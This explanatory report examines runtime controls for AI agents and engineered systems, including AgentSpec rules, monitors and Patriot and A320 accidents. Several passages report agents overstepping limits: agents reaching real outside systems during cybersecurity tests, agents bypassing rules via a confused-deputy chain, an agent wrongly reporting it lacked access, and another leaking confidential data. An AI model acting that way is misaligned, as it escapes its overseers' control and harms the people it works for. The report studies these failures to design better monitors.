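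A violation leads to one or more of four responses:

- The program ends the task.
- The user decides whether the action may go ahead.
- The program carries out a prepared action. For example, if another vehicle is within 10 metres, a self-driving car changes its settings for following and overtaking.
- The language model receives a notice of the violation and proposes a correction.

The last of these gives the weakest protection, because it relies on the same model that proposed the forbidden action. Asking the user is safer but does not scale well. Reid and colleagues warn that people who get a stream of requests eventually approve them by reflex, and a team of agents produces more requests than a single agent.

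Like Simplex, AgentSpec does not depend on the main controller being safe. But a Simplex decision module allows only commands that lead to states it can prove safe, whereas AgentSpec allows any action that no rule forbids, including dangerous ones that the rule writers did not foresee.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent:

| Agent | Test | Result with the rules |
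|---|---|---|
| Code-writing agent | 750 risky instructions, which led the agent to run code 422 times | The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs |
| Robot | Hazardous instructions in ten categories, of which it had carried out up to 79% in a category | It carried out none |
| Self-driving car | Eight scenarios in which the car had broken traffic rules or failed to finish its journey | It complied in every run |

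Wang and colleagues report that the rules stopped over 90% of the code-writing agent's unsafe programs, but the counts in the table give 79%. The share rises to 91% when two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw are left out. Wang and colleagues also inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. The robot completed 54% of safe tasks with the rules and 59% without them. The checks took milliseconds.

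The perfect scores for the robot and the car show that the language can express the necessary rules and that the interception works. They are poor evidence that users would think of the right rules, because Wang and colleagues wrote theirs from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests.

In a further experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, and Wang and colleagues tested them on cases it had not seen. The rules caught 87% of the risky code and 71% of the robot's hazardous tasks, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. A newer model would probably write better rules, but it would still have to predict the danger.

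All of these tests used one agent at a time. Two agents can get around a rule without either of them breaking it. Suppose a customer-service agent isn't allowed to issue refunds but can ask a payments agent to issue them. If the payments agent's only rule is "ask a person about refunds above $500", it will pay a $400 refund that nobody authorised. Security engineers call this a confused deputy. The remedy in Reid and colleagues' report is to check authority again at every sensitive action and to pass on only the permissions a task needs. The payments agent's rule would then need information about who originally requested the refund.

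### Rules about sequences of actions

Some violations consist of several actions that are each allowed on their own. For example, one agent might read a confidential file and save a summary in a shared folder, and another agent might then email the folder's contents to a supplier. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that AgentSpec and similar defences typically inspect only the pending action and, at most, a marker set earlier in the session. To catch the email, a monitor would need one record that covers both agents and shows where the summary came from.

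Newer designs extend the rules to whole sequences of actions. *VIGIL* (2026) keeps the form of an access rule but applies it to everything the agent has done in a run. *MENTOR* (2026) checks the order and details of actions, and when it blocks one, it returns a message with the action to take first or how to correct the details. It also prevents the agent from declaring a task finished while required steps remain. It uses another language model to label ordinary-language information for the rules, so a labelling error could cause a correct rule to fail.

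Agents set themselves new subgoals as they work, so checking a plan once at the start is not enough either. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats approving the initial plan and approving later changes as separate problems.

An acceptable action can also become unsafe while it is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) puts an adaptation loop around an agent that controls a robot. In 1,000 simulated trials, the loop blocked 96% of unauthorised actions before they started. When conditions changed during an action, it detected only 61% of violations, although the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely fell from 100% to 22%. Simpler filters blocked unauthorised actions equally well at the start but detected no violations after that. The trials suggest that rejecting a bad proposal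 is much easier than noticing that a permitted action has gone wrong.

### What an organisation loses at its boundary

The controls described so far assume that one organisation can set the rules for every agent. Reid and colleagues divide deployments into three tiers by the rules the agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations accept shared rules, for example in an online marketplace. In open environments, agents interact with unfamiliar parties on the internet, and no authority governs them all.

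| Control | Singular | Federated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message format | The organisation sets it | Members agree on it, but may interpret the fields differently | Each organisation chooses what its own agents accept |
| Records | The organisation can log every agent | Members must combine their separate logs | Each organisation has only its own logs |
| Testing | The organisation can test all the agents together | Members can hold joint tests | Each organisation must imitate possible strangers, including hostile ones |
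| Stopping and reversing | The organisation can stop any agent and often undo its work | Members stop their own agents and use a dispute process for the rest | Each organisation can stop only its own agents |

A company can move to another tier without deciding to. If it builds a chatbot for human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the system now includes an agent the company does not control.

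Reid and colleagues illustrate the loss of control with a company whose purchasing agent negotiates for several days in a marketplace. The company mistakenly authorises it to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. This is the same fault as in the AWS outage, where a program relied on an old check of a plan's age. Inside one company, a manager could cancel the order, but here the seller may already have shipped the goods, and the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before the agreement would have prevented the purchase, and a cooling-off period would have let the company cancel it.

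In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different people or organisations. They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, sales and contract negotiations. The agents used 2026 models: Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked in its own isolated container with private documents and could reach the others only through messages.

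No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In one scenario, only one agent had internet access, and the others needed that agent to find out who had won the 2026 World Cup. Its built-in web tool did not work, so it reported that it had no access, although it could have fetched a page with a typed command. The agent in charge relied on this report, and the team failed.

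Some agents noticed a contradiction but did not respond properly. In a dispute over a parcel, an agent running a payment service saw that the buyer and the seller had given different tracking numbers. It accepted the seller's unsupported claim that the parcel had gone to the right postcode, even though the seller's own record listed a different one, and held the money instead of refunding the buyer.

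Ordinary scores can miss such failures. In one negotiation, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the seller's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the problem, and it scored 4 out of 10 in a separate assessment of its conduct.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found that an agent's claims were checked only when the rules of the exchange required it, for example through an automatic comparison of results. In their sealed-bid auctions, bidders that tried to deceive gained nothing, because the auction gave the item to the highest authorised bid. This supports building checks into the marketplace or message system, where they do not depend on any agent's initiative. In the parcel dispute, the payment service could have read the postcode from the seller's record automatically.

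The study shows that these failures occur with recent models, but not how often they would occur in ordinary use. Software agents did much of the labelling, with people checking the most important cases. Each company's models ran in particular agent software, so the results cannot fully separate the effects of the models from those of the software.

In open environments, an organisation cannot impose such checks on a stranger's agent. Reid and colleagues advise treating every outside agent as possibly hostile. They say an organisation can either restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions or join voluntary systems for proving identity and reputation, which are still immature. Restriction makes the agent less useful, but it is the better choice for now where mistakes could cause serious harm, because it does not depend on anyone else's cooperation. It also protects against some interactions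 that nobody has predicted, as partitioning does in aircraft.

### An assumption that nothing monitored

An agent can also have access to outside systems when everyone responsible for it thinks it is confined. Shekkizhar and colleagues mention recent incidents in which agents reached other organisations' systems without permission while pursuing their tasks. In some cybersecurity tests in 2026, the models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration let them reach real systems.

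The safety of these tests depended on the models being unable to reach anything outside the test, so this was an obvious assumption to monitor. No working check appears to have stopped the models when the assumption became false. The models' instructions made matters worse by presenting it as fact.

An agent told to treat everything as simulated is a poor substitute for a monitor, because it may interpret a real company's website as a convincing part of the exercise.

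A check outside the model would not depend on the model's judgement. A small program on the test network could try every few seconds to reach a known address on the public internet, and shut down the test if it succeeded. It should test the connection itself and not just read the settings, because the settings may be wrong. A separate gate could block traffic to any machine not on the list of test targets.

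## What weak specifications leave uncontrolled

Every control described so far works from a specification a person wrote down, such as a property to check, a safe set, a list of forbidden combinations or a target temperature. If that specification differs from what people need, a control can enforce it perfectly and still allow a disaster.

O'Reilly's *Chapter 33. Control*, from the accident handbook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a site whose ordinary water supply normally had enough pressure for fighting fires. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and the site switched to another supply. When someone shut off the water by mistake, the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure, so the alarm did not sound.

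### The failures a monitor cannot report

Call the property that the monitor checks φ and the property that people need ψ. For the water supply, φ is "the pressure in the pipe is above the alarm level" and ψ is "water is available to fight a fire". Anything the system does falls into one of four groups:

| | ψ holds | ψ fails |
|---|---|---|
| φ holds | No alarm, and no danger | No alarm, but danger |
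| φ fails | False alarm | Correct alarm |

The shut-off pipe belongs in the top right. Neither a more accurate gauge nor the robustness value would help. The gauge would only measure the trapped pressure more accurately, and if the alarm level is 4 bar and the trapped water is at 6 bar, φ holds with a comfortable margin of 2 bar.

Suppose a system has 100 dangerous failures over its life, of which 70 violate the specification φ and 30 satisfy it. A monitor that misses one in ten violations misses 7 of the 70 and all of the 30, or 37 failures in total. A monitor that misses one in a hundred violations still misses about 31 failures, and a perfect one misses 30. Engineers can reduce that 30 only by changing φ.

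The gap closes completely if φ is so strict that whatever satisfies it also satisfies ψ. But a stricter φ tends to cause more false alarms. A rule that water must be flowing through the pipe would have exposed the closed valve, but it would also have set off the alarm whenever nobody was using water.

### Five kinds of gap

*Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop) collects 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, mostly in aerospace, in which software behaved in a way nobody wanted. The first four examples below come from that collection.

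- A missing requirement: when a SpaceX rocket failed during launch in 2015, the software would not act on a command to open the Dragon capsule's parachute, which might have saved the capsule.
- A category drawn too broadly: in 1999 the software on Mars Polar Lander counted a misleading signal as a landing and shut down the engine too early.
- An unstated operating condition: in 2007, on the F-22 fighter's first overseas deployment, its computers crashed when it crossed the International Date Line.
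- Undefined behaviour when an input is lost: the solar observatory SOHO went into a spin after its software used data from a gyroscope that had no power.
- No rule for which goal yields: a hospital can prevent a surgical fire by stopping the laser or by reducing the oxygen, but neither device's specification determines which.

The kinds overlap. The F-22 case could also count as a missing requirement. Prokop asks whether engineers should have written a requirement about the International Date Line or would have found the error more easily in a realistic test.

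### How the gaps defeat controls that act

The table uses invented cases involving the organ-delivery drone to show how these gaps can affect the other mechanisms. In each case, the control does what its specification requires.

| What the specification lacks | Fallback controller | Resolver | Adaptive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on the organ's temperature | Lands in a field, where the organ warms up | Slows the drone to save battery, so the organ arrives warmer | Holds the planned speed by working the motors harder, which heats the organ |
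| A definition of "flat landing area" that excludes rivers | Lands on the river | Prefers the river to a field farther away | Steers precisely to the middle of the river |
| Any mention of ice | Hovers, which needs more lift than icy rotors can provide | Plans with a battery model for clean rotors | Raises motor power until it reaches the limit |
| A rule for a frozen height reading | Descends as if the drone were still at 50 metres | Compares commands using the wrong height | Keeps correcting an error that never changes |
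| A ranking of delivery and battery charge | Lands within sight of the hospital | Picks the smaller total violation, even if the organ is lost | Speeds up for one goal while a second controller slows down for the other |

A resolver with a weak specification can cause problems that a monitor would merely fail to report, because it searches for the plan with the best score and ignores anything the score leaves out. If the score omits the organ's temperature, the resolver will choose a plan that saves 0.1% of the battery even if it leaves the organ in the heat for another ten minutes. A more powerful solver makes this worse because it considers more plans that improve the score by sacrificing something the specification omits.

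### The Warsaw landing accident

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. It ran off the end of the runway, hit an embankment and caught fire. A pilot and a passenger died.

An A320 slows down on the runway with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. The spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, and the reversers direct engine thrust forwards. Deploying either in flight can be catastrophic, so the aircraft's automatic systems kept them locked until the aircraft passed a test for being on the ground:

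- Spoilers: the struts of both main landing gears are compressed, which takes at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or the wheels on both sides are turning at a speed equivalent to more than 72 knots.
- Reversers: both struts are compressed.

The pilots could not override these tests. A separate condition for the wheel brakes required the wheels on both sides to be turning at more than 80% of a calculated reference speed.

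Another crew had just reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the Lufthansa crew flew faster than usual. The wind reported by the airport would have given them a headwind of about 10 knots. But a weather front was passing, and near the ground they had a tailwind of about 15 knots, above the aircraft's 10-knot limit. They crossed the start of the runway at a ground speed of 172 knots. They also held the right wing low to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first.

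Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, calculated why the aircraft failed both parts of the spoiler test. At first contact, the wings were still supporting 51.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes, which left 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. That was enough to compress one strut, but not the 12.6 tonnes needed to compress both. Even a landing with level wings would have delayed the braking by about four seconds. The wheel-speed test failed because the left wheels were in the air and the right ones were aquaplaning, or riding on a film of water. The light load, worn tyres and about 3 millimetres of standing water made aquaplaning likely.

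| Seconds after first contact | Distance along the runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right wheels touch down |
| 3 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots select full reverse, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left wheels touch down and both struts are compressed |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers are fully extended |
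| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds after the left wheels touched down.

Here φ was "the spoilers and reversers deploy only when the aircraft passes the tests", and ψ was "they work whenever the aircraft is on the runway, and never in flight". For nine seconds and 755 metres, the system satisfied φ and violated ψ. A monitor checking the system against φ would have detected no violation. The category "in flight" was in effect too broad, because it included an aircraft rolling along the runway on one set of main wheels.

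The tests also depended on an unstated operating condition, the aircraft's speed. Leyman calculated that they worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20 knots for windshear, which left 3 knots for gusts. Airbus's manual allowed them to add 15. The aircraft was 29 knots too fast at 50 feet above the runway.

Without the braking delay, and with nothing else changed, the aircraft would have stopped at 2,745 metres by Leyman's figures, less than 100 metres before the end of the runway. Leyman's discussion gives 2,510 metres, but that figure also assumes no aquaplaning. If the crew had kept to Lufthansa's limits on airspeed and tailwind, both struts would have compressed sooner and the aircraft would have stopped at 2,225 metres.

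Polish investigators blamed mainly the crew's decisions and listed the braking design as a contributing factor. Leyman sees little use in singling out one cause. That is fair for this accident, but the design mattered more for future flights because other aircraft used the same logic. The Independent reported that early inquiries had found a previously unknown problem in a system used on many airliners, including some from other manufacturers.

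Leyman understood that Airbus later changed the logic to remove some of the lift immediately on touchdown. The larger A330 and A340 require only one main gear and the nose gear to be on the ground, a rule that would have started the braking at Warsaw about six seconds earlier. A looser test makes it easier to deploy the spoilers by mistake during a bounce, so designers still have to weigh that risk against the risk of braking late. Prokop's collection includes a later crash involving some of the same factors, in which unanticipated landing circumstances combined with the design of a Tupolev 204 in 2012 and five of the eight crew members died.

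### How often serious failures begin in the requirements

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was an inadequate specification in 44% of them, changes after commissioning in 20%, and a fault in design or implementation in only 15%, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small and dates from 1995 or earlier, since HSE's *Out of control* (2003) reuses the incident analysis from its 1995 edition.

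Prokop found that 22 of the 55 incidents, or 40%, came from missing code, often because nobody had anticipated the situation. Only 10 were programming errors in the traditional sense. In 47 incidents the software kept running and produced wrong output, so a simple timer that detects a crashed program would not have helped. Prokop judged that a reboot would have solved the problem in just 4 cases. The 40% probably overstates the share caused by poor requirements, because incidents were classified by whether extra code could have prevented them, and with hindsight it often could.

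The result also depends on how far back a researcher traces each error. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined safety-related errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. About half were functions that the software performed incorrectly, and the human mistake behind such faults was mainly a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of those mistakes. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between development teams, and much less from poor communication within a team.

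Failures in service are more varied. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Empirical Analysis of Safety-Critical Anomalies During Operations*, examined 199 critical anomalies on seven spacecraft after launch. Hardware failures, recovery from faults and special procedures triggered a third of them. Engineers changed the flight software in 44 cases, but in only about 15 of those did they add a new requirement, for example to handle a rare event. The most common remedy, in 61 cases, was to change a document or a procedure.

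Lutz and Mikulski also cite earlier studies that disagree. Lauesen and Vinter examined 200 defect reports from a product's first months in use and found that missing requirements were the most frequent cause. Leszak and colleagues found that implementation defects took up 75% of the effort, but they looked at defects from development, before the product was in use.

That difference makes sense because engineers test code against its requirements, so their tests catch behaviour that violates φ and pass behaviour that satisfies φ but violates ψ. The Warsaw braking logic, for example, met its requirements. As testing improves, a larger share of the remaining failures begin in the requirements. Rushby's *Aircraft Software Certification* describes the same division in aviation, where safety analysis stops at the requirements for a subsystem and the software standard DO-178B (since replaced by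 DO-178C) is about meeting them correctly.

### Whether engineers can find a gap they have not imagined

Several methods aim to find such gaps before they cause an accident. The main objection is that each method can find only gaps that its model can represent.

Hazard analysis is the most established method. In HAZOP, one form of it, engineers describe a system as flows of data and control, then ask what would happen if each value were missing, late, small and so on. Asking what would happen if the load on the strut were small after touchdown leads directly to the scenario of the Warsaw accident. But the analysis only helps if people take the answers seriously. Rushby notes that many analysts disregard scenarios that seem to need very rare events, and that this is a significant cause of real failures.

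An analysis can also identify a hazard and be wrong about the remedy. Boeing's analysis for the 737 MAX included a fault in MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down. Ladkin (2022) explains in *Examples of Emergent Safety-Related Properties* that the analysis assumed pilots could cut the power and adjust the trim by hand, which is almost impossible under strong aerodynamic forces. Two crashes killed 346 people. Prokop classes the case as an "unknown-unknown", something the developers could not reasonably have discovered, but Ladkin points out that the difficulty was already known in the 1960s. Ladkin's point is more convincing, and it weakens the objection, because a better search can bring designers knowledge that somebody already has.

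Rushby's proposed industry-wide hazard models would serve this purpose, and their rules could be very coarse. The rule "A source of energy and a large flow of oxygen can cause a burn" would be enough to flag the surgical laser, without anyone having to calculate when a fire would start.

Another proposal, by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini, is to track how little engineers know about the requirements. As Rushby describes it, engineers rate their ignorance about each part of the requirements as low, medium or high and combine the ratings according to rules. For example, a claim that depends on two parts might take the worse of their ratings. If the result is too high, the engineers consider replacing the least understood part with a simpler one. They need only admit that they know little about, say, how wheels behave on a flooded runway, without guessing what will go wrong. The method is weak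 when engineers are wrongly confident. Boeing's analysts, for instance, would probably have rated their ignorance about manual trim as low. Engineers also can't rate a requirement that is not on the list.

Automated search can find cases that nobody had in mind, particularly if the model leaves details open. One fault in Rushby's self-checking pair appears only if two different inputs give the same answer. An engineer who simplified the processors' function f(x) to x + 1 would miss it, because x + 1 always gives different answers for different inputs. Rushby left f undefined, so the model checker could consider any function.

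The same approach could have exposed the gap in the A320's logic. Let R mean "the aircraft is on the runway", S "both struts are compressed" and W "the wheels on both sides are turning fast". The engineer asks the model checker whether the following always holds:

R → (S or W)

If the model defines R as "S or W", the checker can't find a case in which R is true and both S and W are false, because the definition rules it out. If R is a separate variable, the checker immediately returns such a case, without needing a model of water or tyres. At Warsaw, this case lasted nine seconds. Ladkin recommends this separation in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, with one variable for each condition in the world and another for what the sensors detect. The pilots' manual blurred the two by giving "touch down" of the main landing gear as a condition for extending the spoilers.

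The engineer must then decide whether the case is plausible. They could record "an aircraft on the runway always passes one of the tests" as an assumption and monitor it. The A320's radio altimeter read zero from the first contact, so a monitor that compared it with the ground tests could have detected the disagreement within about a second. The monitor might also give false alarms when an aircraft skims the runway before climbing away.

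The objection is therefore much weaker against searches for missing assumptions than against searches for missing requirements. The checker could find the Warsaw case only because somebody had asked whether the logic would recognise an aircraft on the runway.

People can often recognise an unacceptable result that they would not have thought to list. This is a good reason to follow Prokop's advice to test with real hardware, which has physical effects that nobody modelled, and with random inputs and abnormal conditions. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs many of NASA's spacecraft, uses the same ability after launch. Lutz and Mikulski explain that its operators file an "Incident/Surprise/Anomaly" report whenever a system behaves differently than they expected, even if it has met its specification. The reports include near misses, and some have led to new software requirements. They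 can reveal behaviour that satisfies φ and violates ψ, but only after it has happened and somebody has noticed.

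## The Patriot fire-control failures of 1991 and 2003

A military fire-control system uses sensors, computers and operators' displays to identify targets and to aim and fire a weapon. A gap in its specification can kill people before anyone has seen unexpected behavior to report. The US Army's Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, failed in opposite ways in two wars. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery.

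### How a battery engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates it with other batteries. An engagement runs roughly as follows:

1. The radar scans the sky and detects an object.
2. The computer tracks the object and classifies it from its speed, height and path. It may be an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.
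3. The battery sends a coded radio signal to the object. This is identification friend or foe (IFF), and a friendly aircraft's equipment should reply automatically. The lack of a reply counts towards classifying the object as hostile.
4. The crew checks whether the rules of engagement allow the battery to fire.
5. A launcher fires an interceptor, which uses its own sensor to find the target at the end of its flight.

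According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), how people can intervene depends on the operating mode. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also put the launchers on standby, which prevents them from firing, or abort an interceptor in flight.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and harder to identify, and the Army's early guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in 1991, because engagements with ballistic missiles are too fast and complicated for a person to control directly.

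### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an audit for the US Congress, found that the battery protecting the area had looked for the missile in the wrong place.

After the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the Scud should be when the radar next scans for it. The computer then processes only a small region around that point, called the range gate. An object inside the gate confirms that the target is a Scud.

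The prediction depends on accurate times. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has an endless string of digits, much as one third does in decimal, and the computer had only 24 bits to store it. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the resulting error was

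360,000 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO lists how the error grew and how far it moved the gate:

| Hours of running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

These distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, about 1,680 metres per second, the last distance would be 575 metres. At either speed, the shift was far too large for Patriot to track the Scud. Army officials said that Patriot would lose track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which takes about 20 hours of running, and the battery had been running for over 100 hours.

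### How a partial correction made two times disagree

A slightly slow clock should have been harmless, because tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both recorded times are behind by almost the same amount, the errors nearly cancel when the computer subtracts one time from the other.

Skeel explains why it did not cancel. The software was about 20 years old, and programmers modified it several times during the conflict to deal with fast ballistic missiles. One change added a more accurate way of converting the clock count into seconds. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. Suppose two pulses are exactly one second apart after 100 hours:

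- With the old conversion for both, the computer calculates 360,000.6567 − 359,999.6567 = 1.0000 seconds.
- With the new conversion for both, it calculates 360,001 − 360,000 = 1 second.
- With the new conversion for the later pulse and the old one for the earlier pulse, it calculates 360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds.

In the last case, the computer looks for the missile where it will be a third of a second later. Either conversion would have worked if the programmers had used it throughout. The calculation depended on both times containing the same error. Nobody needed to state that assumption while the program had only one conversion, but adding the improved one made it false.

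### The warnings before the attack

Patriot's designers had expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, to avoid detection by Soviet forces in Europe. In the Gulf, batteries stayed put to guard airfields and ports. The specification gap was therefore an unstated operating condition, and the Army learned of it two weeks before the attack:

- 11 February: data from Israel showed that the gate shifted by 20% after 8 hours.
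- 16 February: the Army released corrected software.
- 21 February: the Patriot project office warned crews about "very long run times", without saying how long that was.
- 26 February: the corrected software reached Dhahran, a day too late.

Army officials could have calculated the missing time limit from the Israeli data, since a shift of 20% in 8 hours means a shift of 50% in 20 hours. GAO found that they had not done so because they assumed that nobody ran the system for that long.

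A monitor that raised an alarm after 8 hours of running would very probably have been enough. Restarting the computer reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds, so restarting every 8 hours would have taken the battery offline about 0.3% of the time. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and seaports, and they could have taken turns restarting. A monitor that compared the two time conversions would have been better, because its designer would not have needed to know how long the system could safely run.

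More operator control would not have helped at the last moment. According to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), the battalion commander saw on a screen that the battery was not tracking the Scud as it came within about 20 miles of the air base. A Scud covers that distance in about 19 seconds, which is less time than a restart takes.

GAO checked the program and blamed the software without reservation. The Army's investigators called a software fault the most likely explanation but said that nobody would ever know for sure. Detailed recordings might have settled the matter, but US commanders had decided not to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Even accurate tracking might not have saved the soldiers, since Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriot interceptors could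 hit Scuds at all.

### The British Tornado

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's mission was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

Early on 23 March, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not reply to the IFF signal, and the crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator. A British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules. It listed several contributing factors, including these:

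- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. The inquiry thought they should have matched the missiles Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault that the crew did not know about. There was a procedure for flying without IFF, but the crew had no reason to use it.
- The battery checked only Mode 4, an encrypted form of IFF. All coalition aircraft also used the simpler Mode 1, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery's equipment.
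- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and so a poor picture of the aircraft around it.

McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left the battery with only one way to identify a friendly aircraft. Mode 1 might not have provided another. The inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF most likely failed to reply because it had lost power, which could have stopped replies in every mode. The power failure is an inference, and the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had replied to any IFF signal during the whole mission.

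The American investigation put more weight on the IFF failure, concluding that it led the system to misidentify the aircraft (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British account is more convincing, because the system should not classify an aircraft as a missile just because it fails to reply.

The best place for a monitor was in the Tornado. The head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure, and that each aircraft's IFF be checked with a control authority after take-off. Either would probably have alerted the crew to the fault. The battery could also have had an alarm for missing codes and data links, and it would have sounded before any aircraft came near.

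Holding fire would have been a riskier fallback. The inquiry believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile, it could have destroyed the radar and perhaps killed the crew while they waited. Sources differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds.

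### The F-16 that fired on a battery

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which is what the Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as. US Central Command said the missile damaged the radar but reported no American casualties, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

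The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, adds that the pilot's side thought the battery was an enemy one. The public findings do not explain why the radar locked on. *Machine Failing* (2024) reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them.

Each side's self-defence rule made sense alone. Patriot crews could shoot at whatever looked like an anti-radiation missile, and pilots could shoot at a radar that seemed to threaten them. Together, the rules let friendly forces treat each other's ordinary behaviour as an attack. More operator control at the battery might have prevented the lock-on, but a person had already decided to fire the missile. A cockpit display of friendly batteries would have addressed the mistake more directly.

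### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that a person would check again before the system fired. The computer could still track and classify targets but could not launch missiles, so standby was in effect a fallback.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. An early-warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, but Patriot was tracking them as unknown aircraft and did not link its tracks to the friendly ones. Patriot then reported a ballistic missile heading for the area it was defending. A Patriot interceptor destroyed the leading jet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

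Accounts differ on what the system had detected and what the command centre ordered. The table compares Central Command's findings, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), with those of Hawley and CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the Navy.

| Account | What the system took for a missile | What the command centre ordered |
|---|---|---|
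| Central Command | The jet | The launch of two missiles |
| CNA | The jet | A switch to operating mode, after which the system fired automatically |
| Hawley | A false track caused by radar interference | Launchers to "ready", as a preparation only |

In Hawley's account, the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, and its sensor found the jet instead. *Machine Failing* describes how such a track can arise when nearby Patriot radars follow the same aircraft and their pulses produce the path of an imaginary ballistic missile. Central Command's summary did not explain the misclassification, so the cause remains less certain than the outcome.

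If interference was the cause, this was an interaction among three components, two radars and an aircraft, that required no fault in any of them. Central Command found that two batteries and the command centre became more certain that the track was a missile because their reports agreed. Interference would have undermined this main reason for the crews' confidence, because two radars that create a false track together cannot confirm it independently.

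The standby arrangement failed because the batteries were in automatic mode. Hawley believes the officer in charge either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Bringing the launchers to "ready" removed the only thing stopping the system from firing. Requiring a separate order to fire would have preserved the second look.

A monitor that compared each new missile track with the positions of known friendly aircraft might also have worked. CNA says information identifying the jets as friendly was available, but that the operator had not been monitoring it and did not examine the track before giving the order.

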